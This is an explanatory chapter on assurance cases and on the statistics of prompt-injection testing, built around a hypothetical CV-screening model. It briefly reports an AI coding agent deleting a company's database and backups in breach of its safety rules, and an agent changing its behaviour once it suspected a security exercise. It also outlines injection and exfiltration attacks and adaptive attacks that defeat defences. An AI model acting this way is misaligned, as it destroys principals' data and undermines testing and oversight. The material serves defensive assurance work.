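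## Assurance cases and what testing can show

A company can choose suitable controls and still be unable to show that they work. For an ordinary product, the established way to show this is certification by an independent laboratory.

### Certification under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The maker writes a security target, a document that lists the product's security functions, and a laboratory checks the product against it. Common Criteria (2022) defines seven evaluation levels, EAL1 to EAL7, and the edition listed by iTeh Standards (2026) keeps them.

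| Level | Evidence about the design | Testing | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic specification and user guidance | The laboratory tests the product against its specification | One who uses published flaws |
| 2 | Outline of the design | The developer tests too, and the laboratory repeats a sample | Basic |
| 3 | Fuller design; controls on the development environment | Tests cover the security functions more completely | Basic |
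| 4 | Design of each module; source code | As level 3 | Enhanced-basic |
| 5 | Design in a semi-formal notation; well-structured code | Tests reach individual modules | Moderate |
| 6 | Mathematical model of the security policy; simple, layered code | More rigorous coverage | High |
| 7 | Mathematical description of the overall design | The laboratory repeats all the developer's tests | High |

A higher level means that the laboratory looked more closely, but only at the functions listed in the security target. Suppose one applicant database has only a login and is evaluated at level 5, while another has a login and encrypted disks and is evaluated at level 2. The evidence for the first database is deeper, but a thief who steals its disk can read every CV. The higher levels also require resistance to stronger attackers, but this requirement applies only to the functions in the target.

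Level 1 might suit the CV company. It is meant for developers who want independent support for the claim that they took due care with personal information, and a laboratory can do the evaluation cheaply without the developer's help. The model itself can't meet the upper levels. Level 6 requires internals of minimal complexity, which rules out billions of learned weights, though the serving code might qualify. Level 7 is practical only for products with a narrow function that suits mathematical analysis.

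Frequent updates are also a problem, because an evaluation covers one identified version. The Common Criteria treat maintaining assurance afterwards as a separate matter. An engineer can often argue that a small patch to ordinary software leaves most of the evidence valid, but that is much harder to argue after retraining, which can change every weight at once. If an evaluation took six months and the company retrained the model every month, the certificate would cover a version the company had already replaced several times.

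A company that rents a model may have no control over its updates. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that suppliers can change a model without notice, so users can't freeze the assessed version.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case starts with a claim, which is a true-or-false statement about a particular system in a particular use. The evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test result or a configuration file, and the argument is the reasoning from that evidence to the claim.

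Assurance cases come from safety engineering. Stroud (2026), in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, traces them to a British law of 1974 that set safety goals instead of detailed rules and left companies to justify how they met those goals. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, offshore operators had to submit a safety case. Some industries have since adopted assurance cases for security. For example, the road-vehicle standard ISO 21434 requires carmakers to argue that their vehicles are secure, according to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025).

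An author can build a case from five kinds of step: making a vague claim precise, splitting it into parts, replacing it with a claim about something equivalent, calculating or proving a value, and attaching evidence. Authors can most easily miss a gap when they attach evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a developer that has successfully tested its procedure for taking a dangerous AI system offline. The test supports the claim only if it resembled a real emergency, so the author must state and defend that as a side-claim. A reviewer might also ask whether delays between the procedure's steps could push the shutdown past the seven days that the case allows.

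### The NCSC's principles-based assurance

The NCSC uses this method to assess products. Duncan A's *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality* explains that the NCSC breaks each broad security principle into claims that a maker can support with evidence. The maker then adapts the claims to its product. If the evidence contradicts a claim or only partly supports it, the assessor reports a risk that the product hasn't been shown to manage, and users have to deal with that risk. The assessment gives no overall pass or fail. Makers can do the assessment alone or ask an NCSC-approved laboratory to validate it. The validation certificate confirms only that the laboratory and the maker followed the proper process.

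NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) applies the approach to internet-connected products. One principle is that only authorised users can reach a product's data and functions. Its claims include that users can see only what their role requires, and that privileged users log in with more than one factor. Paradox's test account needed only a password, so it would have failed the second claim.

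The document also contains a claim that the software validates its input. A maker can show this for a form field but hardly for a language model that reads free text, so an honest assessment of the CV screener would report a risk for this claim. This finding is more informative than a pass or a fail, provided the buyer understands it. For this reason, RISCS's *Assurance by Principle* (2023), an academic policy report on the scheme, recommended that the NCSC keep specialists in communicating assurance.

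### AMLAS and its use for security

The NCSC's claims concern the product as a whole. For the machine-learning part, researchers at the University of York developed a method called AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out. Developers work through six stages, and each stage produces part of a safety case from a ready-made pattern:

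1. **Scope.** They describe the component's job and what the wider system needs from it.
2. **Requirements.** They turn those needs into requirements that they can measure on the model.
3. **Data.** They show that the data for training and testing suits the requirements.
4. **Learning.** They justify how they trained the model and why they chose it.
5. **Verification.** They test it on data that played no part in its development.
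6. **Deployment.** They show that it still meets the requirements inside the finished system.

Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025), in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, apply AMLAS to an object detector for a self-driving car. AMLAS is a safety method, and pedestrians don't normally try to fool the detector and adapt after each failure. To use AMLAS for security, the CV company would have to consider an attacker at every stage. At the data stage it would have to ask who could have falsified the ratings, and at the verification stage it would need testers who change their CVs in response to the results.

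Recent work has begun to include attackers in assurance cases. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), hired testers try to get an AI assistant to fulfil harmful requests, and the developer records how the number of fulfilled requests grows with the time each tester spends. The developer uses these results to estimate how much the safeguards would slow real attackers. This is more useful than a count of blocked requests because it measures the effort an attacker needs. Lee and colleagues apply their own method to a government system that uses AI to evaluate tenders. This system closely resembles the CV screener because outsiders write the documents and have a strong interest in the result.

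### A case for one claim about the CV screener

Suppose the company wants to claim that a hostile CV can't expose other applicants' data. "Expose" needs a precise meaning, so the claim becomes that nothing in an uploaded CV can make the screener reveal one applicant's personal data to another applicant or an outsider. The company scores each CV in a separate run of the model and restricts what each run can access.

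| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A run can't read other applicants' records | A tester logs in with the run's account and requests another record, and the database refuses | Runs may share a cache, a log or uncleared memory on the graphics card |
| A run can't send data to an outsider | The server has no outside connection; code accepts only a score and a short plain-text summary | A recruiter's browser might load a web address from the summary |
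| The weights contain no applicant's personal data | Engineers removed names and contact details before training; a search of summaries finds no past applicants | An unusual career can identify somebody without a name |
| Opening the CV can't run code that reaches the records | A separate process with no access to the records converts each file to text | An unknown flaw in the conversion software might let code escape |
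| The system in use is the one the reviewers examined | Servers compare hashes and settings with the approved ones at each start | An engineer may widen access during an emergency and forget to undo it |

The doubts are well founded, since EchoLeak got data out of Microsoft's assistant through an image address, and LeftoverLocals showed that some graphics processors leave one program's data for the next to read. The company can address some of them with further controls, such as displaying summaries as text that browsers won't turn into links. It can't fully address the doubt about unusual careers unless it trains on much less detail. But a leak to an outsider normally requires both accessible data and a way to send it out, so probably only a recruiter would see a remembered career.

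Now suppose the company wants the screener to compare candidates, so it gives the model access to every CV and an outside connection, and instructs it never to disclose one applicant's details in response to another's CV. Most of the case now depends on a single sub-claim, that the model ignores instructions hidden in CVs. The evidence would be the company's tests and the results the model's developer has published. The strongest doubt is that somebody will find wording that works and that none of the testers tried.

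Stroud's talk gives an example of what can happen when a rule exists only as an instruction. In April 2026, according to the founder of PocketOS, an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request. When asked to explain, the agent accurately listed the safety rules it had broken.

The two versions also need different kinds of evidence. When the database refuses an unauthorised request, the tester can read the rule that caused the refusal and see that it covers every request from that account. There is no such rule to read when the model resists a hidden instruction, so the tester has to try another instruction. Retraining also invalidates the evidence about the model's behaviour, whereas in the restricted version only the sub-claim about the weights needs new evidence. However, the restricted screener can't compare applicants with each other.

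### How far the evidence favours outside limits

Experiments mostly support the restricted version. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from a model's instructions. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, while a fixed filter on the output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The test favoured the filter, though, because it counted a leak when the output contained the secret or a long enough piece of the instructions, and the filter blocked the same kinds of match. A secret spelled backwards could have escaped both. Some of the researchers work for a company that sells tools for checking AI systems.

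A smaller experiment in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* tested Progent, which uses fixed rules to limit what an agent's tools may do. Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with the defence in mind did no better, at 2.6%. The experiment used one weak model and one style of adaptive attack, so stronger attacks might still get through.

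Outside limits can also be badly designed. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs that user approval is secure if it covers an agent's exact action but insecure if it covers only the tool, because an injected instruction can use the approval first. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) finds that a list of approved web addresses can stop secrets leaking but still let an attacker make the agent fetch an approved address the user never asked for. These proofs cover simplified models of agents, so a company would need a further sub-claim that its own software matches the model.

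### How many clean tests are enough

If the company does rely on the model's behaviour, it needs to know how much a run of successful tests proves. Suppose hidden instructions succeed at a rate *p* and the tests are independent. The chance that *n* tests in a row find no failure is

(1 − p)^n

A screener with a 1% failure rate has a 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. The chance is even lower if the failure rate is higher, so 300 tests without a failure support a failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. When no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately this upper limit. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

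A 1% failure rate may sound low, but attackers can try more than once. The chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At 1%, an attacker with 1,000 attempts has a 99.996% chance of at least one success. To hold that chance to 5%, the failure rate must be no more than about 0.005%, or one in 19,500. Showing this at 95% confidence takes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000513) ≈ 58,400 clean tests

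The number of tests grows in proportion to the number of attempts:

| Attempts by attackers | Highest tolerable failure rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 |
| 10 | 0.51% | About 580 |
| 50 | 0.10% | About 2,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | About 58,400 |

The same arithmetic applies to published results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent test, the result supports a failure rate below about 2.3%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The real rate may be far lower, but 129 tests are too few to show that. The result also depends on the model's additional safeguards, since Anthropic reported that 3.70% of browser attacks succeeded without them.

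### Why adaptive attackers break the calculation

The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the attacks to come. That kind of assumption is reasonable for a factory sensor that fails by chance, but an applicant who wants an interview looks for wording that works and can reuse it once they find it. The screener's failure rate therefore depends on who is writing the CVs. Even if the screener passes 58,400 tests with ordinary attacks, a new attack could succeed on the first attempt.

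This has already happened to published defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and co-authors, 2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap for a set of agent defences, some of which did well against fixed attacks but failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones.

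A defence can also fail suddenly after a long run without a serious leak. The most durable model-based defence in Deep and colleagues' experiment leaked at most fragments over 276 rounds of ten attacks, then leaked nearly everything in the next round. A tester who counted only serious leaks and stopped after 2,500 attacks would have calculated a failure rate below 0.12%.

Repeated attempts aren't independent either. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, in which attacks on a coding agent succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last figure would be about 99%. Some targets are probably much easier to attack than others, so an average over many test scenarios could be too pessimistic for one company and much too optimistic for another. Results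 also transfer poorly between settings. The 200 failed attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat reported would support an attack success rate below 1.5%, but only for the restricted coding environment, since the same model did far worse with a graphical interface.

A public contest shows how hard it is to collect a proper sample. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting strangers to email an AI agent and trick it into revealing a secret. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with about 15 lines of security instructions. According to Willison (2026), it had resisted 6,000 attempts by June, which would support a failure rate below 0.05% if the attempts were a proper sample. But most of the early attacks were single emails instead of patient conversations. After about 500, the agent noted in its memory that it was probably seeing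 a security exercise, and it began to skip messages that looked like attacks. The later emails therefore tested an agent that already expected attacks. Willison was impressed by the result but still advised against using such an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

Testing is still worthwhile because one successful attack is enough to disprove a claim that the model always resists. An NCSC technical director named only as Kate told Powell, in an interview for BCS, the British computing society, that since nobody can test an AI system against everything, its builders should make sure that a failure does limited damage. For the CV company, that means relying on limits on access to the applicants' data and using tests of the model as supporting evidence.

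### Whether assurance cases invite confirmation bias

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people who have to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed the danger. The people preparing it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades.

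One disaster doesn't show how often this happens, or whether a checklist would have done better. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke fit the same pattern, since the designers had tested them with attacks that were too weak and published reassuring results. Some of those designers may have lacked the time or skill to attack their own work. Either way, the CV company shouldn't rely only on tests by the engineer who wrote the filter.

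Independent review is one way to address this. Stroud describes how the British nuclear industry justifies complex computer systems with two separate bodies of evidence. The first shows that the manufacturer followed good practice, and the second comes from analysis and tests by people independent of the manufacturer. The same technique can't count towards both. A small company could follow the principle by giving an outside tester the account that the run uses and a week to try to reach another applicant's record.

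Another reply is to put the doubts in the case. Specialists call a recorded reason to doubt a claim a defeater. In eliminative argumentation, the author builds confidence by finding defeaters and ruling them out one by one, and keeps any that remain visible in the case. The last column of the CV company's table is a start on this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the related point that writing out the argument helps a team notice missing steps in its own work.

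A biased team can still record only weak doubts that are easy to refute, so researchers are trying to make the search for doubts depend less on the team. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes using language models to propose these doubts, called defeaters, and another model, trained on experts' judgements, to rate them. This could raise doubts that a biased team would leave out, but a person still has to decide whether the answers to them are good enough. The best safeguard is probably an outside reviewer who is paid the same whether or not they find a problem.

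### Matching the evidence to the risk

Risk affects the amount of evidence needed through both the number of attacks the company expects and the chance of a success that it can tolerate. With the 50 hostile CVs a year from the earlier calculation, holding the chance of any success to 5% takes about 2,900 clean tests. If a success would do more harm and the company needs to hold that chance to 1%, it takes about 14,900. For a serious risk, removing the model's access soon becomes cheaper than continuing to test its behaviour.

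For a screener that only scores CVs, the company could reasonably write the assurance case itself and have a colleague who didn't build the system repeat the access tests. A screener that also emailed candidates could cause larger losses, so it would need outside testers who adapt their attacks. The factory whose model schedules repairs to its presses has more at stake, so it should have independent analysis as well as tests. It might also ask for a mathematical proof of the small piece of code that stops a press when an inspection is overdue. For all three systems, the executive who authorises the system should see the remaining doubts along with the claims.

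The case also shows what to recheck when something changes:

| Event | What the CV company rechecks |
|---|---|
| It retrains or replaces the model, or edits the prompt | The sub-claim about the weights, and anything that relies on the model's behaviour |
| It gives the screener a new tool, data source or connection | What a run can read and send, and whether the main claim still covers the right harm |
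| It updates the file converter or the serving code | The access tests and the separation of the converter |
| Researchers publish a new attack | Every doubt that the attack makes more plausible |
| A test fails, or data leaks | The whole case, with the screener switched off until the company understands the cause |

*OntoGSN* (Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) stores an assurance case as a database so that software can help keep it up to date, and demonstrates this on a case about a language model's resistance to attack. The CV company's case is short enough to check by hand. If the company rented its model, it would also need the supplier to promise notice of updates, and could run a fixed set of old attacks every day in case the supplier failed to give notice. A review date is also useful, because an attacker's new method may not be public and an engineer may change the access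 rules and forget to report it.
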